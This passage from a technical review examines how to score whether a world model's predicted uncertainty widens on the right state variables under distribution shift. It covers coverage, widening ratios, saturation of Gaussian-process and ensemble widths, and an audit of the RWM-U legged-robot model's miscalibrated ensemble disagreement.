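coverageᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ |eᵢₙ| ≤ k σᵢₙ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the errors are Gaussian and the widths are right, coverage is 68% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 2. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) recommends reporting the average interval length alongside coverage, because a method can reach the target coverage with intervals too long to be useful.

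Coverage shows how often a prediction misses but not by how much. A variable whose errors are always five widths has a coverage of zero, and so does one whose errors are always fifty. The mean absolute error divided by the mean width separates them:

error over width = mean |eᵢ| / mean σᵢ

For a calibrated Gaussian, the ratio of mean absolute error to predicted standard deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A ratio of 1 would therefore mean that the predicted standard deviations are too small and need to grow by 25%.

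Both measures describe one condition at a time. The widening ratio compares the two runs of each pair:

wᵢ = exp( mean over pairs of log( σᵢ with the shift / σᵢ without it ) )

Taking logarithms gives growth and shrinkage equal weight. If a width doubles in one pair and halves in another, wᵢ is 1, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Khan and Šiljak also use logarithms to average their ratios, and they report typical errors as medians because a few bad runs can dominate a mean. On their slippery floor, the median error in the block's position was 16 pixels and the mean was 25.

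The remaining two measures compare variables with each other. The rank correlation puts the variables in order of width, puts them in order of error, and correlates the two orders:

r = correlation over i of rank(σᵢ) with rank(|eᵢ|)

The rank correlation between width and error across the variables in a prediction is 1 if wider variables always have larger errors, and negative if the order tends to be reversed. The rank correlations usually reported for reward penalties rank whole predictions instead. Rank correlation ignores size, so widths that are all a hundred times too small can still score 1.

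The localisation share measures how much of the widening falls where it should. Let A be the set of touched variables, together with any downstream variables that the error has reached by the horizon in question:

share = Σ over i in A of max(0, log wᵢ) / Σ over all i of max(0, log wᵢ)

This score is an illustration made for this text, not an established measure. Widths that shrink count as zero widening, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A model that widens every variable by the same factor scores the fraction of variables that belong to A, which is the natural baseline. The score is undefined if nothing widens. It also doesn't measure how much the widths grow, so a model that raises the velocity width from 0.050 to 0.051 and changes nothing else scores 1.

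### Five models of the cart

In this example, the cart is coasting at v = 1 when the velocity coefficient drops to 0.7, and each model predicts one step ahead. The friction adds an error of 0.2 to v'. Ordinary randomness, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives p' and c' their usual mean absolute error of 0.04. The position error hasn't started to grow at this horizon, so A contains only v. Four of the models below have a usual width of 0.05 on every variable, and the fifth outputs 0.20 whether or not anything has changed. Cells with three values list p, v and c in that order.

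| Model | Widths under the shift | Coverage at k = 2 | Error over width | Widening ratio | Rank correlation | Localisation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 95%, 100%, 95% | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 1, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 95%, 2%, 95% | 0.8, 4.0, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Widens everywhere | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 | 4, 4, 4 | undefined | 0.33 |
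| Widens on the wrong variable | 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | 95%, 2%, 100% | 0.8, 4.0, 0.2 | 1, 1, 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always wide | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | undefined | undefined |

Coverage identifies the silent model and the one that widens on the wrong variable, since only 2% of true velocities fall inside their intervals. But the model that widens everywhere and the model that is always wide both have 100% coverage, so they would pass a test that only requires coverage of at least 95%. This is a common way to read coverage; Gustafsson and colleagues, for instance, prefer a method that covers too much to one that covers too little. A stricter tester could object that 100% exceeds the nominal 95%. The excess on p and c is clearer at k = 1, where these models cover 100% and a calibrated model covers 68%.

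These two models have identical widths under the shift, so even the strict reading can't be used to tell them apart. They differ only in the matched runs, where one model's width was 0.05 and the other's was already 0.20, so their widening ratios are 4 and 1. The always-wide model and the silent one both have a widening ratio of 1, because neither changes its widths, but they differ in coverage. Reporting both measures for each variable distinguishes all five models.

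A constant width can also have the right coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues tested a simple form of conformal prediction that gives every input an interval of the same length, set from the model's errors on held-out data. The intervals covered almost exactly the intended 90% of true values when the data had not shifted. Similarly, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

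The localised model's ratio of 1.0 for velocity is correct because the friction pushes every velocity error in the same direction by about the same amount. When all errors are the same size, the right width equals that size, so the ratio is 1. The 0.80 benchmark applies to errors with a Gaussian distribution around zero.

The rank correlation and the localisation share add little when a reader has only three numbers to compare. They are more useful for a model like that of the four-legged robot in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, which predicts 45 variables. Testers should then report undefined scores, because dropping them before averaging removes the silent and always-wide models from the comparison instead of counting them as failures.

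### Statistical traps

The choice of units can produce a good score even when the model hasn't responded to the shift. Suppose that the silent model records battery temperature in thousandths of a degree. Its temperature width becomes 50 and the usual temperature error becomes 40, while the velocity width and error are still 0.05 and 0.20. Temperature now has both the largest width and the largest error, and the rank correlation goes from undefined to 0.87. Dividing each width and each error by its own value in the matched run before ranking fixes this. But if a variable's usual width is close to zero, a tiny increase can multiply it a hundredfold and dominate the localisation share, so the plain widths should appear next to the ratios.

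Another mistake is to count every recorded step as separate evidence. The robot data in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* contain 10,000 steps of 45 variables, or 450,000 pairs of error and width. But consecutive steps are nearly identical, and the data contain only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. To account for this in its error bars, the paper resamples whole stretches instead of single steps, as Khan and Šiljak did with whole rollouts.

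If only a few independent runs are compared, a change in the same direction in all of them is weak evidence that the shift affected a width. If the shift had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to show a small rise or a small fall, so four pairs would all agree by chance with probability 2/2⁴, or 1/8. At least six pairs are needed to bring that probability below the customary 5%. Similarly, a thousand rollouts through one trained network show only how that network behaves, and a network trained from different starting weights might show uncertainty in different variables.

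Variables in the same state are not separate trials either. If a robot stumbles, the errors in its joint angles, joint speeds and body height all rise together. If widths grow on 40 of 45 variables, the cause may be a single event, so the result may be much weaker evidence than 40 heads in 45 coin tosses. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports that an earlier draft counted coupled variables as separate trials, which made the weakest evidence in the paper look like the strongest. The corrected analysis keeps the 45 variables together whenever it shuffles the data to see what chance alone would produce.

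Errors and widths both tend to grow with the horizon, which can make widths seem more informative than they are. Suppose a model's width is always 0.05 one step ahead, 0.10 two steps ahead and 0.15 three steps ahead, for every run and every variable. These widths can't show which runs or variables will have larger errors, but if errors also grow with the horizon, pooling the three horizons gives a strong correlation between width and error. Khan and Šiljak found that, in every condition, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors of pooled forecasts as well as ensemble disagreement did. Within any single step, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.19 to 0.28. The correlation should therefore be computed separately at each horizon, or at least compared with the correlation between step count and error.

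Averaging coverage over variables can cancel out opposite mistakes. Suppose that the errors in p, v and c all have a standard deviation of 0.05 and that the model's widths are 0.20, 0.0235 and 0.05. Coverage at k = 1 is then 100% for position, 36% for velocity and 68% for temperature. The average is 68%, which matches the target, although only temperature has the right width. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports a real case of cancellation across pieces of data instead of variables. The paper rescaled the widths with a separate multiplier for each horizon and tested them on new episodes. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks, each on one piece of held-out data at one horizon, were close enough to the target.

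The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on the plans a system chooses to carry out. Planners tend to choose plans whose forecasts are too optimistic, so a thorough test would report the measures for chosen plans separately from those for random ones.

### What earlier benchmarks scored

The idea of testing uncertainty under a graded shift comes from image classification. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also tested text data, and advertising data in which they replaced a growing share of each record's categories with random ones. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method of estimating uncertainty. Ensembles performed best overall, and five members gave most of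 the benefit. Calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration under shift. For example, temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained classifier's confidence using held-out data, worked well on unshifted images but did worse than other methods once the images shifted.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether models that predict a quantity stay calibrated under distribution shift. They assembled eight image datasets, half of them medical, in which the test images differ from the training images. They first adjusted each method's 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of the true values on held-out data from the training distribution. One task was to count cells in synthetic microscope images. When training and test images had the same range of counts, coverage stayed very close to 90%. When the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200, the coverage of an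 ensemble of Gaussian networks dropped to about 59%. In intermediate cases, coverage fell progressively as the difference between the two ranges grew. On the six real-world datasets, none of the five standard methods reached 90% coverage.

These studies established that uncertainty which is right in familiar conditions usually becomes too small under a shift. But each image had only one label or count to predict, so the studies could not test whether uncertainty grows on the right variable. Their shifts also changed only the images, not the rule that relates an image to its label or count. A blurred photo of a cat, for example, is still labelled "cat". Khan and Šiljak make this second criticism of the standard tests of uncertainty under shift, which corrupt images or move to a new city or season but never change the rule.

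Searches of the literature up to December 2026 turned up no established benchmark that scores whether a world model's uncertainty grows on the right variables. Some recent work comes close. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that uncertainty needs a protocol instead of a single number. It calls for calibration at each horizon, action-dependent confidence, and repeatable perturbations with adjustable settings, but it doesn't call for a breakdown by state variable. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* scores whether a method correctly names the main component of a shift in a robot's motion, but it doesn't test whether a model's stated widths grew on the affected variables.

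### Test beds that already exist

Much of the software for such a benchmark already exists. *stable-worldmodel* gives each of its built-in environments a list of named factors, such as the block's colour or the friction of the floor. A tester can set one factor to a chosen value and leave the rest unchanged. The value then stays fixed for the whole episode, so any effect comes from a lasting change and not from noise that varies between steps. These environments also return the true state at every step, so the tester can compute an error for each variable. A change partway through a run, like the ones Khan and Šiljak made, would need extra code.

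The published tests on the platform measured success at planning. In the task with the T-shaped block, one world model reached 50.8% of goals taken from randomly controlled runs. Changing the canvas colour alone cut this to 6%, and changing the pusher's shape cut it to 26%. The tests varied colour, size, angle, position, shape and velocity, but the results don't include friction or mass. Over 256 runs in each of four settings, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so success at planning is weak evidence about the predictions and even weaker evidence about their widths.

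*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the same platform to test whether a model that represents each object separately plans more robustly than one that represents the scene as a whole. The paper builds two sets of variations that change one factor at a time. The set for the T-shaped block varies nine factors: the colours of five things in the scene, and the size and shape of the pusher and the block. The set for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube varies six, including the cube's size, the camera angle and the brightness of the light. Each factor has a training value and a few unseen ones, such as a cube of 12 or 28 millimetres instead of 20.

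These variations are good controls for step 7 of the test because changing a block's colour doesn't change how it slides. But all the models failed when an object's shape changed, which Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute to the new shape altering how the objects push on each other. A shape change is therefore a poor control, because it affects both appearance and dynamics, and an uncertain model could be reacting to either. The sets don't vary friction or mass, and their only score under these shifts is planning success. On the cube task, that score has a limited range because random actions already succeed 48% of the time.

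A tester using either test bed would have to supply the widths. Several of the platform's world models output a single prediction of a latent state, so the tester would need either to train an ensemble and translate its predictions into named variables, or to choose a model that predicts those variables directly.

Without a simulator, the changed and unchanged conditions have to come from recordings. *ControlledShifts* (2026) shows how to do this for models that predict the paths of moving objects. It measures some property of each scene in one collection of recordings, trains on the scenes with ordinary values, and tests on those with unusual ones. Because all the scenes share one format and quality, the chosen property is the only intended difference. But no two recorded scenes differ only in friction, so the widening ratio has to compare groups of different runs, and part of any widening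 may come from other differences between the groups.

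## When does wide uncertainty stop carrying information?

A model's uncertainty is saturated when its widths sit at or near a maximum and no longer vary with the input, the shift or the variable. Saturation takes three forms. Some models have ordinary widths in familiar conditions but maximum widths after any shift, even a slight one. Others, like the always-wide model of the cart, output the maximum on every input. In the third form, the widths grow with the strength of the shift, but by the same factor on every variable. The opposite failure is variance collapse towards zero, which *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found in a robot model.

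### How much a width reveals

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If S is the condition of the world and W is the list of widths, it is

I(S; W) = H(S) − H(S | W)

H(S) is the entropy of S, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the condition before seeing the widths. H(S | W) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing them. With base-2 logarithms, both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

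Suppose that half of the cart's runs take place in familiar conditions. The other half are divided evenly among a slightly sticky track, a very sticky track, a slight fault in the battery's cooling and a severe one. The observer then needs an average of 2 bits of information to identify the conditions of a run. Learning whether anything has changed takes 1 bit. When something has changed, learning which variable is affected takes another bit, and so does learning how strong the change is. Since only half of the runs involve a change, each of these adds 0.5 bits to the average.

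| Widths | Whether | Which variable | How strong | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every condition | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| At the maximum after any shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At the maximum on every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise equally on all variables | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A width that never varies leaves H(S | W) equal to H(S), so it reveals nothing, and no later processing can change that.

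A width that carries no information can still meet its coverage target. Suppose 90% of the cart's steps are on the familiar track, where the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and 10% are on the sticky track, where friction adds 0.2 to every error. If the model always outputs a width of 0.10, an interval of two widths on either side of its prediction is ±0.2. That interval covers nearly all of the familiar steps and half of the sticky ones, which meets a 95% target overall, even though a constant width has zero mutual information with any other variable, including which track the cart is on.

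### How a Gaussian process reaches its ceiling

The variance formula for a Gaussian process only ever subtracts from the prior variance α², so α² is a ceiling. For a single training point, with α² = 1, a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at distance d from that point is

1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01

| Distance | Variance | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
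| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 1.00 |

The width grows eightfold as the distance increases from 0 to 1 length-scale, but by less than 1% beyond 2. A shift that moves the input two length-scales away therefore produces almost the same width as one that moves it twenty.

The ceiling also erases differences between variables. Suppose the cart's velocity process has a length-scale of 1 for speed and its position process has a length-scale of 3. At a speed 2 units from the training data, the velocity variance has reached 98% of its ceiling and the position variance 37%. At 9 units, both exceed 99.9% of their ceilings. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), a work on molecular simulation, describes the variance as in practice just a measure of distance from the training points. If the two processes shared the same length-scales, their variances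 would therefore rise together at every distance.

A longer length-scale postpones the ceiling, but it also makes the model too confident about inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran into this trade-off with a surrogate model, a network that replaces the expensive molecular part of a fluid simulation. They trained it on the swirls that form behind a cylinder and tested it on three shifts of increasing severity:

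- the same flow in regions where the swirls have weakened
- Couette flow, a smooth flow between two parallel plates
- random numbers with no physical meaning

Tuning the Gaussian process, mainly its length-scale, made its uncertainty less saturated, but it still ranked Couette flow as more unfamiliar than pure noise. Couette flow is simple and a network can often predict it, yet the network's internal representation of it lay far from those of the training data.

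Ebert and colleagues also scored how reliably each method gave shifted samples more uncertainty than familiar ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With only the surrogate's image-compressing part, the tuned Gaussian process scored 0.998, 1.000 and 1.000 on the three shifts. These scores are compatible with saturation, because a model whose uncertainty jumped to its maximum on every unfamiliar input would also score 1 on all three. Any good detector scores 1 when the shifts are strong enough. The scores are probably also optimistic, because the Gaussian process was tuned to separate these same datasets. They don't show where the uncertainty was high, because Ebert and colleagues averaged it over the whole flow field.

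### Bounds on a network's variance

Chua and colleagues introduced a ceiling deliberately, after the variance outputs of their networks had sometimes exploded on unfamiliar inputs. They bound each output by the lowest and highest variances that the network produces on the training data. Their code works with log-variances and uses a smooth function instead of a hard cut-off, but it amounts to

bounded variance = m + vM / (v + M)

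where v is the network's raw variance, m is the lower bound and M is the upper one. When v is small compared with M, the result is close to m + v. When v is very large, the result approaches m + M. The network learns both bounds during training, and a small penalty discourages it from pushing them further apart than the training data require.

This ceiling is the noise on the noisiest training inputs, whereas a Gaussian process's ceiling is the variance it had before seeing any data. If the roughest stretch of the cart's track gave a velocity width of 0.10, then M is 0.01. With a negligible m, raw widths of 0.2, 1 and 10 become 0.089, 0.0995 and 0.100. If new friction added an error of 0.2, the width would still be at most 0.10, so a saturated width can also be too narrow.

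The bounds don't apply to ensemble disagreement, so the total width in PETS can still grow when the members' means move apart. A penalty that uses only the members' own widths, as MOPO's does, is capped wherever those widths have bounds.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this construction, training an ensemble world model with a learned maximum and minimum for each state dimension. Separate ceilings can mislead a search for the variable that the shift touched. If the ceiling is 0.10 for velocity and 0.02 for temperature, velocity will have the larger width after every severe shift, even a failure of the battery's cooling. The widening ratio removes much of this error because it compares each width with its usual size.

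*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) sets the variance ceiling directly instead of letting the training noise determine it. The method blends the network's variance with a fixed value η, giving η more weight as the input moves away from a set of points that represent the training data. This keeps the variance from exploding or collapsing and allows a ceiling high enough for cautious predictions. But all sufficiently distant inputs still get the same variance.

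### Categorical predictions

Some models divide a variable's range into K bins and predict a probability for each. The usual measure of uncertainty is then the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a prediction over K bins can't exceed ln K, the value it takes when all the bins are equally likely. With ten bins for the cart's velocity, the maximum is 2.30. A prediction spread evenly over five of those bins has an entropy of 1.61, so spreading it over all ten would add only 0.69.

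Entropy also ignores the distance between bins. If a model splits its probability equally between two bins, the entropy is 0.69 whether the bins represent speeds of 1.0 and 1.1 or speeds of 0 and 2. The standard deviation accounts for distance, but it is limited by the range the bins cover. If they cover speeds from 0 to 2, the standard deviation can't exceed 1, even if new conditions push the cart to a speed of 5, which no bin represents.

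In an ensemble of categorical models, the number of members also limits the measured disagreement. Disagreement is often measured as the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. This difference equals the information that the outcome gives about which member produced it, so with M members it can't exceed ln M. Five members can therefore disagree by at most 1.61 nats, even if the variable has a thousand bins.

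### Ensembles that level off

Disagreement about a continuous variable usually has no limit set in the code, but experiments show that it can stop growing even as error grows. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs of indoor scenes to predict properties of each pixel, including depth and shading. They distorted the test images in 11 ways, each at five intensities. On the shading task, the uncertainty of a standard deep ensemble rose with the error at first, then stopped near 0.15 while the error kept growing. The uncertainty of their own ensemble kept rising, so the distorted images did not make the plateau unavoidable. Its members used different versions of the image, such as edges or greyscale, and had received extra training to output high uncertainty on noisy and blurred images.

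Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, measured the effect where a single number sets the size of the shift. Their networks predict the energy of a carbon crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. They squeezed and stretched diamond, graphite and graphene, and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, by:

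- resampling the training data
- starting from different random weights
- switching off random parts of one network
- saving one network at different stages of training

With all four kinds and all three materials, the uncertainty rose modestly at first, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell as the error kept growing. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can signal that a model is extrapolating but does not reliably indicate how far. A fall is worse than a plateau because the same width can then occur at both a mild strain and an extreme one.

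Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because average uncertainty and average error were mostly similar on held-out data from the training distribution. For graphite and graphene, the plateau became visible only when strain went up to 20% instead of 10%.

The cause is still unclear. The main networks used the hyperbolic tangent, whose output lies between −1 and 1, so extreme inputs might push every network to the function's flat ends, where further changes have little effect. Kurniawan and colleagues found that the last layer's outputs for graphene were at these extremes under strong compression and more spread out where the uncertainty was high. But the outputs were also at the extremes near the crystal's normal spacing, well inside the training data. SchNet, a network with a different architecture, was also overconfident when it extrapolated, and its uncertainty levelled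 off in some cases.

These experiments involve images and energies rather than next states, so they are only indirect evidence about world models. Also, not every ensemble's uncertainty levels off. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) perturbed tabular data with progressively stronger noise and found that epistemic uncertainty grew at every step. A plateau could still appear beyond the strongest noise tested, and the graphite experiment shows that a narrow test range can easily miss one.

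### How to detect saturation

If the maximum uncertainty is known, the simplest check is to measure what share of predictions come close to it, for instance within 1%, separately for each variable and for familiar and shifted runs. If the share is high in both kinds of run, the model's uncertainty is always wide. If it is high only in shifted runs, the uncertainty rises to its maximum under the shift. For Gaussian processes, *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) provides a graded measure of how much the data have reduced the variance at a given input. In the one-point example above, the reduction is 36% at distance 1, 2% at distance 2 and about 0.01% at distance 3.

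Another check is how much the widths vary. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean, which is zero when the width is constant. The result depends on which runs are included. If a model outputs a width of 0.05 on every familiar run and 0.20 on every shifted one, the coefficient is 0.6 over an equal mix of the two, which looks like useful variation, but zero over the shifted runs alone. The same calculation on the widening ratios of different variables gives zero when all their widths grow by the same factor.

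Widths can vary without being informative, though. Levi and colleagues constructed a forecaster whose widths are random and unrelated to its errors, and showed that it is perfectly calibrated by a standard interval-based definition. They recommend sorting predictions into bins by width and comparing the typical width in each bin with the typical error. Random widths fail this test because the typical error is about the same in every bin. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) also point out in *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models that predict whole distributions, that varying widths are desirable only if some predictions are harder than others. A graded friction test deliberately creates such differences in difficulty.

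For an ensemble whose width has no known maximum, the most direct check for saturation is how the width changes with the severity of the shift. In the graded friction test, a model has saturated if its velocity width jumps to 0.20 at the mildest setting and stays there. If the width stays at its usual value at every setting, it is unresponsive instead. Ensemble disagreement was unresponsive in Khan and Šiljak's shoving test, where it stayed the same for every strength of shove.

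The comparison should use the same number of steps ahead each time, because even an accurate model's widths can level off along a rollout. If random jolts with a standard deviation of 0.05 hit the cart at every step, the correct velocity width is 0.05 one step ahead and 0.093 five steps ahead. It then approaches 0.115, because friction gradually removes the effect of old jolts.

Finally, a tester can use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecast matches the true distribution. The interval score, one of the rules in *ScoringBench*, combines coverage and interval length in one number. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value y with probability 1 − α, it is

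score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better. Each unit of interval length raises the score, and a miss raises it much more. The table below gives scores for the five cart models from the friction test, using 95% intervals. Each is the sum of the expected scores for position, velocity and temperature, all on a common scale.

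| Model | Familiar track | Sticky track |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Silent | 0.70 | 4.76 |
| Widens everywhere | 0.70 | 2.35 |
| Widens on the wrong variable | 0.70 | 5.31 |
| Always wide | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The localised model does best on the sticky track because it is penalised for a long interval only on velocity. But an average over both tracks depends on the share of steps from each. The always-wide model scores better than the silent one if more than about 41% of the steps are on the sticky track, so a benchmark made up mostly of shifted conditions can reward saturation. Scores should therefore be reported separately for each condition. Landsgesell and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed with the scoring rule, which is a reason to fix the rule before the test.

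### Is maximal width the honest answer?

A model seems right to report its maximum uncertainty when the training data give no information about an input. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) treats a Gaussian process's return to its prior variance as an advantage, since simpler models extrapolate with unjustified confidence. *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) shows that the relevance vector machine, a kernel method related to the Gaussian process, does worse, because its variance can shrink as the input moves away from the data.

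The argument holds for a ceiling that represents ignorance, but not for one set by the noisiest training data. The argument also applies to only one variable at a time. A speed far outside the cart's records justifies maximum width for the next velocity, but not for the battery temperature, whose rule doesn't involve speed.

Some decisions need only a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Ebert and colleagues suggest sending flagged inputs back to the full simulation, which gives the right answer whatever was unfamiliar about them. A model whose uncertainty jumps to its maximum after any shift is good enough for this, although it would also send back inputs that the surrogate could have handled. If its uncertainty were always at the maximum, it would send back every input and the surrogate would save no time.

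But an operator can't learn from a halt what to repair, and a planner can't learn which forecasts it can still rely on. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found a similar division in image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. When the paper degraded the test images with noise and blur, accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap with the true labels, fell from 0.764 to 0.517 under a mild shift and 0.186 under a strong one. A second score, for how well the uncertainty separated wrong pixels from right ones, fell from 0.765 to 0.648 under the mild shift and 0.655 under the strong one, where 0.5 is chance. This score was nearly the same under both shifts, even though the strong one reduced accuracy far more. When it drops below about 0.70, the paper recommends flagging whole images for review instead of individual pixels, because the uncertainty can still rank images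 by their expected error but is too noisy to identify the wrong pixels.

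## Do the widths track error in models that predict physical state directly?

A model's widths are easy to check when it predicts named physical quantities, because a sensor or simulator also measures each quantity. One such model, the Robotic World Model (RWM), predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) added uncertainty estimates to RWM in *Offline Robotic World Model* and later renamed the extended model RWM-U.

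Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested the released model in two papers in November 2026. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* examines the model's uncertainty in detail. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* adds experiments with controllers but restates the earlier uncertainty results, so its uncertainty figures are not an independent replication.

### The robot and the recordings

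RWM-U's state has 45 variables: the body's velocity (three), its rate of rotation (three), the direction of gravity relative to the body (three), and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. A recurrent network, the trunk, reads the last 32 states and actions and condenses them into one vector. Five small output heads use that vector to predict a mean and a variance for every variable. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, and controllers train on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

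The code computes two widths for each variable: the average of the heads' own standard deviations, and the ensemble disagreement, also expressed as a standard deviation. Only the disagreement affects the controller, as a penalty on its reward. Li and colleagues report that the disagreement closely follows the prediction error along a rollout. They also report that the heads' own variance stays low, and they take this as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness. Their evidence for both statements is a plot, with no correlation or coverage rate.

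Singh rebuilt the model and, before training anything, confirmed that its losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. The released recording contains ten simulated 20-second episodes, enough for 20 non-overlapping stretches, each with 32 steps of history and 368 steps to predict. No released file records the released model's training data, so the model may have been trained on these episodes. Singh therefore also trained new models and tested them on held-out episodes.

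### Good ranking, wrong size

The disagreement ranks errors well. Singh compared the single number that the reward penalty uses with the total error at every step of the 20 stretches. Up to 100 steps ahead, the rank correlation was 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did at every horizon from 8 steps on, but in Khan and Šiljak's pushing task the step count had done just as well.

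Part of this success comes from separating difficult stretches from easy ones. The linear correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61 over the full 368 steps. It was 0.88 across the averages of the 20 stretches, but dropped to 0.42 once Singh removed the average differences between stretches and between steps. So disagreement is better at identifying a bad rollout than a bad moment within one. An experiment in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* fits this pattern. Correcting a rollout with the robot's true state when disagreement was high left more error at 368 steps than making the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule.

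The size of the disagreement is wrong at every horizon. Each row below averages over all steps up to the one named:

| Steps ahead | Error over width | Coverage at one width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% |
| Calibrated Gaussian | 0.80 | 68% |

Several years earlier, Lu and colleagues compared ensemble penalties and reported their rank correlation and linear correlation with the true error separately. Singh names this study as the closest precedent. Neither correlation would have revealed the problem in the table, because neither depends on the overall size of the widths.

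A reward penalty can tolerate some miscalibration. If every width were too small by a factor of 8, a penalty weight 8 times larger would make up for it. When Li and colleagues tuned this weight, controllers trained with weights of 0.5 or less exploited the model's mistakes and failed on the real dynamics, and those trained with weights of 2 or more became too cautious. But no single weight can correct a factor that grows along the rollout. A weight tuned for one model may also fail on another. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the heads of newly trained models disagreed two to four times as much as those of the released model. Under the same weight, controllers trained in the new models learned to end the imagined episode at once, because each further step added a penalty larger than any reward they could get from walking.

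### Mistakes that all members share

The disagreement is too small even one step ahead, when the input is the true state and no error has built up. Singh divided the squared error by the squared error that the disagreement implies, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the disagreement accounts for all of the error. The ratio was 174 for the released model, 7.6 for new models with five heads on one trunk, and 2.6 for five models trained separately.

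*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why even separate models fall short. It distinguishes noise in the system, uncertainty about the model's parameters, and model inadequacy, which means that no parameter setting would fit the system. Disagreement among the models can reflect uncertainty about parameters, but it can't reveal an inadequacy that they all share.

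Suppose air resistance slows the cart in proportion to the square of its speed, so v' = v − 0.1v², and each member of an ensemble can fit only a straight line. Over speeds from 0 to 2, the best line is v' = 0.8v + 0.067. With enough data, all members converge to this line and their disagreement vanishes. Yet at v = 1 they predict 0.867, but the true value is 0.900, and they predict that a stationary cart will start to move at a speed of 0.067.

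A learned variance can reveal this kind of mistake. A variance output fitted to the errors of that line gives a width of about 0.03 at v = 1 and 0.07 at v = 0, although the cart has no randomness. Abbas and colleagues found that learned variance can indicate where a model is too simple, and that this complements what an ensemble detects. RWM-U has both a learned variance and an ensemble, but its learned variance collapsed.

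### Heads that share one trunk

If h is the vector that the trunk produces from the recent history, and gₘᵢ is the function that head m uses to predict variable i, then

disagreement about variable i = standard deviation over m of gₘᵢ(h)

Two histories that produce the same h therefore produce the same disagreement about every variable. Suppose the cart's trunk keeps the current speed and push but drops the previous speed, which is the evidence of friction. A sticky track and a normal one then give the heads identical inputs whenever the current speed and push are the same. The heads can't disagree more on the sticky track, however many there are and however differently they were trained.

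In the released model, the trunk has 636,672 parameters and each head has only 77,492. Li and colleagues describe the heads as a bootstrap ensemble, in which each head would train on its own sample of the data. But Singh found that the released code for offline training trains all heads on the same data, so they differ only because of their random starting weights.

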